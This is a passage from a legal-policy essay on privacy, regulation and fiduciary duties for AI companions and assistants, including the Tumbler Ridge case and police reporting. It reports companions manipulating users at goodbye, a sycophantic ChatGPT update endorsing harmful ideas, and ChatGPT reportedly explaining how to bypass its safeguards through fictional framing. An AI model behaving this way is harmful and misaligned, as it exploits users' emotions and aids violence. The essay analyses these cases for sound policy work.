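China has gone further in regulating the relationship between users and AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that five government bodies published Interim Measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the problems that prompted them. Digital Policy Alert's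 *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026) records that article 16 places duties on companies that provide these services, and classes it as cybersecurity regulation.

In the draft they published in December 2025, regulators proposed to tackle dependence by requiring providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to end the session promptly when a user asked to leave. The draft also required separate consent before a provider trained its models on users' sensitive personal information. An American legislature could probably adopt the rule on ending sessions, and some states have passed their own laws on AI companions.

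But the Chinese rules do not give users the kind of private space protected in *Entick* or by the German court. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest among the rules' aims, alongside individual rights. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped issue the rules, and China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to assist the police. A user in Shanghai may be better protected than one in Chicago against a companion that encourages emotional dependence, but much less protected against police seeking the transcript.

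### Who is bound, and can the user sign the protection away?

The German right restrains the state directly and companies only indirectly. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *IT security vulnerabilities* (2021), the complainants objected that police could keep software flaws secret to exploit them, leaving everyone's devices open to criminals. The judges held that the state must help protect people's systems from attacks by third parties, but dismissed the complaint because the complainants had not shown that existing laws were inadequate. A user could cite this duty when asking for better legislation, but not to sue OpenAI.

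The European Convention can apply to the conduct of private parties in a similar way. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer had read an engineer's messages to his brother and his fiancée on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found against Romania because its courts had not properly protected him. For instance, they had not checked whether the company had warned him how closely it would monitor him. The US Constitution places no comparable duty on American courts.

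For most users the GDPR matters more than either ruling, because it binds companies directly. Consent under the GDPR must be specific, informed and freely given, and people can withdraw it at any time. A company that relied on a single click on "accept" to cover everything it did with a companion's chats would probably break these rules. The AI Act's ban on manipulation goes further, since it makes no general exception for users who agree.

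The GDPR does not always require consent, however. A company may also process data to perform a contract, or to pursue a legitimate interest that users' interests do not outweigh. The Digital Omnibus proposal would confirm that developing an AI system can be such an interest, while giving people an unconditional right to object. For ordinary chats, European users might then have to look for an opt-out, as the woman who sent ChatGPT her photograph did. Stricter rules apply to health, sexuality and other sensitive subjects, which come up often in companion chats.

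German constitutional law also faces a problem like the one in *Hoffa*. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2008 that the secrecy of telecommunications protects the people in a conversation from outsiders, not from each other. If someone in a private chatroom voluntarily gives an intelligence officer the password, the officer does not breach that secrecy by reading the messages. It is as hard to say in Germany as in the United States whether an AI company is an outsider or a participant. If it is a participant, the user must rely on data protection law to stop the company from voluntarily handing over the conversation.

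## What duties would home-like protection place on developers?

Most of the law of the home restrains people who are trying to enter. An AI company already has access to users' private information, with their permission, so a legislature that wanted to give users home-like protection would have to regulate what the company does with that access. The duties would need to be specific, because nobody could tell whether a company had followed a general instruction to "respect the user's privacy". Each duty in the table below comes from a rule about the home and has a test that a regulator or auditor could run.

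| Rule about the home | Duty on the developer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor's licence covers only certain places and purposes | Use what the assistant hears or opens only for what the user wants it to do | Compare a log of every file and memory it opened with the user's requests |
| A householder can tell a mailer to stop writing | Turn off listening, notifications or a type of suggestion at the first request, and keep it off after updates | Give the instruction on test accounts and look for lapses |
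| A resident may burn a diary | Erase the recording, the transcript and anything derived from them by a fixed deadline | Plant an unusual phrase, delete it, then search the company's systems |
| Nobody may hide a microphone in someone's bedroom | Show when the microphone is on, and keep no profile of people who have not agreed to one | Stage a conversation with strangers and inspect what the company stored |
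| A doorstep seller must explain the buyer's right to cancel | Name any sponsor before the recommendation, and let users refuse all paid recommendations | Compare the company's sponsorship contracts with transcripts |
| A caller may not put a foot in the door | Answer a goodbye with a goodbye, unless someone may be in danger | Send thousands of goodbyes and classify the replies |
| A warrant must name what police may search | Release conversations only for a warrant, and challenge demands that do not identify an account | Publish the number of demands and objections, and let a reviewer read a sample |

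"Developer" here means the company that controls the behaviour in question, whether it makes the app or supplies the model. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that each firm should be responsible for what it controls. The firm that trains the model would be responsible for its training goals, and the firm that monitors and revises the companion would be responsible for how it does so.

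### One evening in a shared flat

Nina and Tom share a flat. Nina bought the speaker in the kitchen, set up its AI assistant and connected it to her email and calendar. Late at night she tells it things she tells nobody else, so for her it is also a companion. Tom uses it as an alarm clock and has never seen the terms of service.

Suppose Nina asks her assistant when her friend Sara is coming to dinner. While searching her email for the answer, the assistant opens a letter from a fertility clinic about an appointment. Under home-like protection, it would be allowed to remember the appointment and keep that morning free, because Nina gave it access to her inbox to help her. The company would not be allowed to use the letter to choose advertisements or train a model. A stricter rule requiring the assistant to forget everything as soon as it had answered would be easier to check but would make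 the assistant much less useful.

Suppose a smart speaker mistakes a voice on the television for its wake word and records a dinner guest, Sara, saying that her husband has moved out. Sara won't see the speaker's recording light if she has her back to it. The company could promise to discard strangers' voices, but to recognise a stranger the system has to analyse her voice and compare it with the residents' stored voiceprints. Deleting any recording in which nobody asked the assistant for anything would be simpler, and is close to what European regulators already advise for false wakes.

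Sara then notices the light and tells the speaker to stop listening, but Nina says it can stay on. In *Randolph*, a husband's refusal at the door outweighed his wife's invitation to the police. Sara doesn't live there, so the case gives her no right, but its reasoning about ordinary manners applies here, because few hosts would go on recording a guest who had just objected. The speaker should stop listening when anyone in the room tells it to. A guest might turn it off as a joke, but Nina can easily turn it back on.

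After Sara has gone home, Nina mentions that she is sleeping badly, and the assistant recommends a $90 weighted blanket. The manufacturer pays the assistant's developer for such recommendations. The speaker has no screen to show a label, so the assistant must name the sponsor aloud before it names the blanket. Nina can also refuse all paid recommendations in advance. An auditor could ask the same question from two test accounts, one with paid recommendations turned off, and compare the answers.

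At eleven Nina says goodnight, and the assistant replies that there is one more thing, about Sara. This is the hint from the farewell experiments, and it exploits something a guest said in confidence, which the company should not have kept. The assistant should say goodnight and stop. But a rule against saying anything else after a goodbye would be too strict, because the assistant should still be able to mention that the oven is on. An exception for danger, and for anything the user has asked it to mention, would allow the warning about the oven but not the hint about Sara's marriage.

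When Nina tells the assistant to delete the evening, the company must erase the audio, the transcript and any notes the assistant made from them, but it should leave Tom's alarm alone. Sara can't delete anything because she has no account, and she may not know she was recorded. A short default storage period would protect her better than a right to delete that only Nina can use. Because a company cannot easily remove what a model has learned from a recording, it should wait until Nina's time for deleting her conversations has passed before training on them, even if she has agreed to share them.

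Around ten that night, someone burgles the flat downstairs. The next day, police order the company to hand over everything that speakers in the building recorded between nine and eleven. Nina, Tom and Sara cannot object to a demand they haven't heard about, so the company has to object for them. If the police return with a warrant for the speaker in the burgled flat, the company should comply, because fighting every demand would delay investigations that a judge had properly approved. Published figures would show whether a company ever resists demands, but an independent reviewer would have to read some of them to judge whether it resisted the right ones. If the company had kept its other promises, it would have little from Nina's kitchen to hand over.

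### What American companion laws require

Few of these duties currently bind the company behind the AI in Nina's flat. American laws on AI companions deal mainly with suicide, children and telling people that they are talking to a machine.

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, comes closest to the duties on data and sponsors. It covers chatbots that offer something like therapy, and it protects adults as well as children. With narrow exceptions, the supplier may not sell or share what a user types, or use it to choose advertisements. If the chatbot promotes a product in conversation, it must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsor. The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the law and can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation. The law would not cover Nina's assistant unless its company presented it as a source of mental health treatment, or a reasonable person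 would take it for one.

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversation, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the company to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The company must give this notice when a conversation starts, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. It must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

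The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. The company must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. The Act relies on users to enforce it, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and at least $1,000 per violation. It excludes a stand-alone smart speaker only if the speaker neither sustains a relationship nor says things likely to cause an emotional response. Nina's late-night conversations might therefore bring the kitchen speaker within the Act, even though Tom uses it only to wake up.

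In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) count eleven states with chatbot laws by June 2026. The most demanding of the new rules protect children. In September California enacted SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the official digest published by CalMatters (2026), the law removes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors. From July 2027, companies must instead assess a companion's risks to children before releasing it and submit to independent audits. Public prosecutors can sue, and so can a child who suffers actual harm from a violation.

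Several parts of Adam's Law resemble the duties in the table. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists default settings that only a parent can change, including time limits, no notifications and limits on what the companion remembers between conversations. The law also strictly limits targeted advertising in children's chats. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

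New York's second law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers generative AI that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language, which includes most general assistants, but it exempts customer service and other limited tools. It bans twelve features for minors. A chatbot may not tell them that it has feelings, flatter them or encourage them to keep their conversations secret. It also may not use personal matters that they mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law voids any waiver of its requirements, including one in a company's terms of service.

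The memory rule is a severe version of the duty to use data only for the user's purposes. Read literally, it would stop a tutoring chatbot from taking account of dyslexia that a pupil had mentioned the week before. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law also burdens adults, because a company may offer the banned features only to people whose age it has checked, and it cannot simply take their word for it. It must then delete the age data, unless another law requires it to keep them.

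Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 take effect on the same day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Washington will forbid companions from telling minors that they need to buy something to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Oregon will require companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Injured users can sue in both states, and in Washington a judge can increase their damages up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap, according to Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law*.

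Federal law adds little specific to companions. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companions for harm to children, make money from engagement and use what people tell them. The Commission was using its power to study an industry, so it did not accuse any company of breaking the law. It can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

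Two Senate bills from autumn 2025 would go further. As introduced, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue the makers of AI systems under federal product liability rules. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### A duty of loyalty

A company could obey every rule in the table and still find a new way to exploit Nina. If the law stopped her companion from pleading with her to stay, the company could have it start its best stories five minutes before her bedtime. The law has long handled this kind of problem with fiduciary duties. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has power over someone else's affairs and must use it in that person's interests. This duty of loyalty is deliberately open-ended, because nobody can list every way to violate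 it.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, applied the idea to technology companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that people give online companies sensitive information and depend on them without understanding how they work, much as patients depend on doctors. The law can stop a doctor from selling a patient's secrets without violating the doctor's freedom of speech, and Balkin thought it could restrict online companies similarly. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, proposed that companies should not process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The design rule matters for companions because a companion can plead with a user to stay without using any personal data.

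Balkin's proposal never took hold in law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks attributes this to its focus on social media platforms, which have no defined purpose and whose users do not really delegate anything to them. Companies market AI systems, by contrast, as advisers, therapists and companions. A court would decide whether a company owed fiduciary duties based on how it marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation and how people relied on it. Marks thinks courts could start now, without new legislation, and should not let companies disclaim the duties in standard terms.

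On this approach, the company would probably owe loyalty to Nina but not to Tom, even though they use the same speaker. Marks would bar companies from taking kickbacks or exploiting emotional reliance. The payment for recommending the blanket looks like a kickback, and naming the sponsor might not make it lawful. Fiduciaries can often keep a conflicting interest if the client gives informed consent, but one spoken sentence at bedtime is weak evidence of such consent.

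Lange argues that developers owe users four duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A company takes on these duties once it has designed a product that invites people to rely on it to act for them, and they become more demanding as people disclose more and stay longer. They can apply to a general assistant that someone has used for months. A conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody is harmed, just as a trustee may not invest trust money in a venture she profits from, even if the investment does well. A regulator could therefore act without waiting for proof of harm.

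Lange also suggests measures that an auditor could check: the staff responsible for retention figures would not control the companion's training, outside reviewers would examine that training, and the company would record its reasons for decisions that affect users. But separating the staff may not be enough, because a company can train a model directly on whatever keeps people talking, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice. Lange concludes that a company must stop the activity if it can neither remove the conflict of interest nor prevent it from shaping the product.

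Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes money by holding people's attention, a duty to users would require directors to serve two groups with opposing interests. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would distract from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies. Even Hartzog, in a passage quoted in Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law*, has written that the industry's "mandate to maximize shareholder value" leaves no human resource unexploited.

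Balkin answered the legal objection by pointing out that directors may pursue profit only within the law. A statutory duty to users would bind them just as laws against dumping waste in a river do, even if breaking it would raise the share price. Some AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement, so it gives Nina no claim.

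The practical objection is stronger. Directors who must choose between a vague duty to millions of users and a precise revenue target will tend to read the duty narrowly. Lange warns that companies might adopt the recommended procedures and leave the underlying conflict unresolved. Legislators would therefore do better to enact the specific duties first and use the duty of loyalty to cover what those duties miss. A rule against rewarding a model in training for longer conversations would be much harder to misread than a duty to serve users' best interests.

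Loyalty is also harder to enforce when assistants act for their users. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways to keep a human agent honest, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may fail with software that works very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. If Nina's assistant compares four hundred blankets in a second and orders one, she cannot supervise the choice. She would need a record that someone else could inspect, and the company would need to be liable for what the record showed.

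### What family law adds

Clare Huntington, a family law professor at Columbia, thinks general consumer law overlooks a distinctive feature of companions, their users' feeling of being in a relationship. Her *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law* argues that the state already regulates close relationships because it has an interest in supporting good ones and limiting harm in abusive ones. She would borrow family law's practice of correcting imbalances of power, and the rule that people who offer therapy need expertise and a licence, but she does not want the law to treat a chatbot as a spouse. Other proposals in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* include product liability for chatbots that worsen anxiety or depression, and licences for AI engineers.

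Huntington's approach helps explain why notices that a companion is not human achieve so little. In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, she says the bigger danger is that people attach to companions as they do to other humans. Nina could do that while knowing she was talking to an AI. The article suggests that regulators ask whether users can detach, whether they know the empathy is synthetic, and whether there are safeguards against over-reliance and abuse. Only the first question has an obvious test, which is to say goodbye to the companion and see what happens.

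Family law is less helpful when an adult chooses to stay. In *McGuire v. McGuire* (1953), Nebraska's highest court refused to make a prosperous farmer spend more on his wife while the couple still lived together, because it did not want to manage their household. Courts intervene much more readily after violence or in a divorce. By analogy, the law might protect Nina from a companion that threatened her but not from one that took up all her evenings. But the analogy is weak, because the Nebraska judges were respecting a married couple's privacy, while companion users are, as Huntington says, "actually in a relationship with a tech company", which has no family life to respect.

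### Notice before a companion changes

A company can also end a user's relationship with a companion or change it drastically. Tenancy law deals with a similar imbalance, since the landlord owns the tenant's home. In most American states, a landlord must give a month-to-month tenant written notice to leave, often about thirty days ahead. The landlord generally may not change the locks to force the tenant out, and must go to court if the tenant refuses to leave. Companion users in the United States ordinarily have no such protection.

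Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, gives three examples of sudden change. After Replika's February 2023 update, the share of posts about mental health in a user forum rose roughly fivefold. Character.AI tightened its filters during 2023 and 2024, so characters people had talked to for months became evasive or broke character. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it endorsed harmful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

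Someone whose friend turns cold can ask the friend why, but the user of an altered companion can ask only the companion, which did not make the decision. Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls for words that Cyrano feeds to Christian. Even if she knew about the arrangement, she could not hold Christian answerable for words that were not his. For Lange, the wrong is designing a product that leads people to expect commitment while keeping the power to rewrite the product at will. A company whose companion says "I'll always be here for you" should therefore be willing to honor the promise or stop the companion from making it.

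Lange would require developers to submit changes that affect established relationships to independent review, give users advance notice and time to opt out, and let them take their conversation history elsewhere. These duties would give users protections similar to a tenant's notice period and chance to remove their belongings.

The ChatGPT episode shows a problem with the comparison. If OpenAI had needed to give thirty days' notice of every change, it would have had to leave a harmful version running for a month. Lange accepts changes for legal or safety reasons if the company discloses those reasons and they are the real ones. Notice of the original update would have been more useful, but OpenAI had not intended to make ChatGPT flatter users, and a company cannot announce a personality change it has not foreseen. A duty to give notice therefore works best for deliberate decisions, such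 as removing a feature, erasing memories or retiring a model.

Changes that a company makes for the user's good are more contentious. Suppose the company decides that Nina relies too heavily on her companion and makes it cooler towards her. Lange would regard this as a breach of good faith even if the company was right and had warned her, because she had not agreed to let the company decide how she should use the companion. The company would have to justify the change and, if possible, leave the choice to her. This rule is sound if Nina chose the companion's warmth, but it goes too far if the company had made the companion clingy to keep her talking, because the company should not need her permission to stop exploiting her.

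Withdrawal is easier to announce in advance. In late October 2025, Character.AI said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters by late November, and it limited their daily use in the meantime. New York's second law may cause a more abrupt change on 1 January 2027, when companions must stop claiming to have feelings when they talk to teenagers in the state and stop using what those teenagers confided in the past. The law does not require companies to warn the teenagers first.

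European law already gives consumers something close to a tenant's notice. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a company may change a digital service during a contract only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. If the change would make the service significantly worse, the company must give reasonable advance notice. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within thirty days, unless the company lets them keep the unaltered version at no extra cost. The directive also covers most services that people pay for with personal data instead of money.

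A right to cancel helps Nina less than it helps someone who uses a photo-editing app, because she fears losing the companion. Keeping the old version would suit her better, but no company can run every retired model forever. An American legislature could require companies to give three months' notice of a planned withdrawal, keep the old version available during that time and provide a copy of the conversations. Nina would then have time to prepare, but she would have no right to keep the companion permanently.

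## Should a developer be able to look in when someone is in danger?

Rules about how a company uses conversations matter less if the company cannot read those conversations. A developer with no access to Nina's chats could not show them to its staff, use them to choose advertisements or hand them to the police. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History because it moved that data onto users' devices. But a developer that cannot read a conversation also cannot notice that the user is planning a killing or a suicide. Police can break into a home when someone inside is dying, but they have no similar way to get into a well-sealed chat system.

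### How sealed processing works

Sealed processing is a design that prevents a company from reading its AI's conversations. Ordinary encryption protects a message only on its way to the company's server, where the company decrypts it so that the model can process it. A sealed system instead decrypts the message inside a protected area of the company's computer that the company cannot look into.

Suppose Nina asks a sealed assistant about a lump she has found. Her phone first checks the server. The server's processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a record of the exact software it is running, a step called attestation. The phone compares the record with a public list of approved software and sends nothing if the two don't match. If they match, the phone encrypts the question so that only a protected area of the server can decrypt it. The model works out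 an answer there, in memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The system then encrypts the answer, sends it back, and deletes its copies of the question and answer.

The provider still learns when a request arrived and roughly how long it was. Some systems pass requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. WhatsApp can see that someone has opened its sealed chat with Meta AI but not what they ask or what the AI answers, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026).

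These protections can fail. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors by attaching equipment to the computer's memory, and a company has that kind of physical access to its own servers. The company also writes the app that checks the server, so a dishonest update could send a second copy of the user's question elsewhere. Publishing the software makes cheating easier to catch, but only if outsiders examine it. Sealed processing also doesn't stop a husband from reading his wife's conversations on her unlocked phone.

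### From a proposal to WhatsApp

In March 2026, Christakis proposed a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. Users would choose a clearly labelled option with stronger encryption, no training, no advertising, short storage and a memory separate from other chats. The mode would minimize human review but not necessarily end it.

Two months later, Meta announced Incognito Chat for its AI on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Christakis considers it the first mass-market system of this kind. Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* explains that Meta does not store the conversations on its servers and that messages disappear by default. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still listed open questions about how outsiders could verify Meta's claims.

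Apple and Google have comparable systems. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple lets researchers inspect the server software. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, does similar work for some features on its Pixel phones.

An AI companion is harder to seal than a tool that summarises a recording, because its user usually wants it to remember things. A sealed companion could keep its memory on the phone and send the relevant parts with each message. The company would have nothing to hand over, but anyone who got into the phone could read years of confidences.

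A model that runs entirely on the user's device does not use a server. Its maker may never learn that a particular person uses it, and has no account to close if that person becomes dangerous. Users can often alter a downloaded model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

### What OpenAI saw before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI could read the conversations at the centre of this debate. In June 2025, its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Van Dort (2026) reports in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed her posts, which described scenarios of gun violence. According to Claims Journal (2026), the lawsuits allege that a safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled it. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

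On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, killed five students and an educational assistant, and killed herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before going to the police. The company had since loosened its criteria, because a user may plan violence without mentioning a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today. Sam Altman later apologised to the town.

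The parents of a girl badly wounded in the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting sued OpenAI in March (The Associated Press, 2026). Witnesses filed 30 more lawsuits around the start of September. British Columbia's premier blamed these on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the cases, arguing in September that they belong in British Columbia because they raise questions about the province's policing, mental-health care, schools and gun regulation (Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026)).

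Both sides rely on the chat logs. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction, and had called an ammunition device she made "super cute". OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. In a filing that became public on 7 December, it said ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) adds that, by OpenAI's account, she complained about the newer version's cautious answers and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

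OpenAI had tried to keep the logs sealed, citing privacy, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, allowing only narrow redactions, including of advice on weapons. According to The Canadian Press, she noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.

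A sealed system would have prevented OpenAI from finding the first account. But eight people died even though the company found it, so access to conversations does little good without a sound rule for acting on them. If OpenAI is right that she left for other tools, watching one service may also push a determined person towards another.

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes two other cases that suggest reports to the police can help. In May 2026, the FBI told police in Florida that OpenAI had reported a man who had allegedly spent months telling ChatGPT how he would murder his former girlfriend. Local police identified her and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty to charges over the threats and stalking and received eight years' probation. In Brazil, police arrested a man who had told ChatGPT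 he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son. Nobody can know whether either man would have gone through with it, though the Florida police had evidence from outside the chats that the danger was real.

### When OpenAI calls the police now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current procedure. Software scans conversations and accounts for signs of danger, and trained staff read what it flags along with the surrounding conversation. They send the most worrying cases for a deeper investigation, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts. If OpenAI finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police.

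That policy covers danger to other people. In an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not reporting users who might harm themselves, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It now relies on other people in the user's life. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert about acute distress, but they cannot read the chats. Adults can name a trusted contact.

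Many people were furious when OpenAI first disclosed that it might report users, the journalist Al-Sibai found. In September 2026 two users sued the company, alleging that it let "strangers" at outside firms review millions of chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI is also defending itself against people who say it did too little with what it read.

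The policy is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI would not tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many users it has reported, and Christakis found that companies publish almost nothing about their error rates. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the legal scholar Michael Geist responded to the Canadian government's anger by calling for openness about these decisions instead of more police reporting. Published figures would at least show how many reports a month the company's loosened criteria produce.

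### Entering a home to save a life

The test for entering a home without a warrant in an emergency comes from *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006). Officers answering a noise complaint looked through a kitchen window and saw a teenager punch an adult, who spat blood into the sink. They went in and stopped the fight. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the entry because the officers had "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside was seriously injured or in imminent danger of serious injury.

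The Court returned to this test in January 2026. William Case, a Montana man, told his former girlfriend by phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a click, then a pop, then silence, and called the police. The officers knocked and shouted but got no answer. Through the windows they saw an empty holster and what they took for a suicide note. About forty minutes after arriving, they went in. Case threw open the curtain of the closet where he was hiding, and an officer who thought he was holding a gun shot him in the abdomen. Case recovered, and a jury convicted him of assaulting an officer.

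In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana* (2026), Case argued that the officers had needed probable cause to enter his home. Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that probable cause is a standard for criminal investigations and that meeting the *Brigham City* test was enough. She also rejected the weaker test that Montana's courts had used, which required about as much suspicion as an officer needs to stop someone in the street. Officers who enter to help may search no further than the emergency and their own safety require.

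Justice Sotomayor agreed but warned that the police can make a mental-health crisis worse. She cited research finding that people with serious mental-health conditions are seven times more likely than others to die in encounters with the police. Officers might do better to call the person, ask a relative to help or bring in a specialist.

The federal Stored Communications Act has a similar exception for stored messages. A provider may give their contents to a government agency if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. In 2002, Congress removed a requirement that the danger be "immediate." The exception does not require providers to disclose anything. It also covers only American agencies, which may help explain why OpenAI's warning about the man in Brazil went through the FBI.

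Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts go further and hold that it does not apply, AI companies would not need the emergency exception, because the Act would not stop them from voluntarily giving conversations to the police. Users would then have to rely mostly on the company's own policy.

### Would the test for entry work for a report?

A company could adopt the *Brigham City* test almost word for word, but the test would probably not have changed what OpenAI did in June 2025. OpenAI stayed silent because it saw no imminent plan, and Van Rootselaar did not attack anyone until eight months later. An officer outside her house with the same information would have had trouble justifying a forced entry.

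The threshold for a report should arguably be lower than for an entry, because a report is less drastic. Police who receive one can check whether the person has a gun or has threatened anybody, as the Florida officers checked on the former girlfriend. But a report can also bring armed officers to the door of someone who was writing a thriller, and Sotomayor's figures show how dangerous that can be. Scale also makes mistakes more likely. If OpenAI wrongly reported one in every 100,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users, the police would receive 12,000 false alarms.

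OpenAI also gets its evidence differently from the police in Montana, because it scans everybody's conversations. The Montana officers went to Case's home after a woman who knew him called them, and they looked through the windows before they went in. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), the Supreme Court denied the police a similarly broad power, refusing to give them an "open-ended license" to enter homes out of general concern. Officers in that case had entered a man's home and taken his guns after he had left for a psychiatric examination.

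A private company may choose to scan, but a law ordering it to scan for the police could turn its employees into government searchers. Congress has avoided this problem with child sexual abuse material by requiring online companies to report material they know about, but not to look for it. A law on threats of violence could do the same, which would leave companies free to offer sealed services.

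For companies that do read conversations, a better test would still require objective facts but replace imminence with a judgment of how likely and how serious the violence is. Someone who keeps bringing up shooting children at a named school might meet that test without mentioning a date, but a novelist who asks one question about rifles would not. Kagan's limit on what officers may search would also work well here, because the company could send the messages about the school and withhold those about the user's depression or sex life unless they were relevant to the danger. An independent reviewer would also need to examine a sample of reports, since a judge can rule on a police entry afterwards but may never hear of a report that led to nothing.

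People who are a danger only to themselves need a different rule. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in *Case* that the common law has long let private citizens enter someone else's property to prevent serious harm, but generally not when they know the person in danger doesn't want help. That partly supports OpenAI's practice of turning to a trusted contact before the police. This approach is less reassuring when the user has named no contact, or when the crisis itself is why they refuse help.

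### The therapist's duty to protect

These rules allow people to intervene but don't require it. American law generally imposes no duty to rescue another person, but some relationships create one.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

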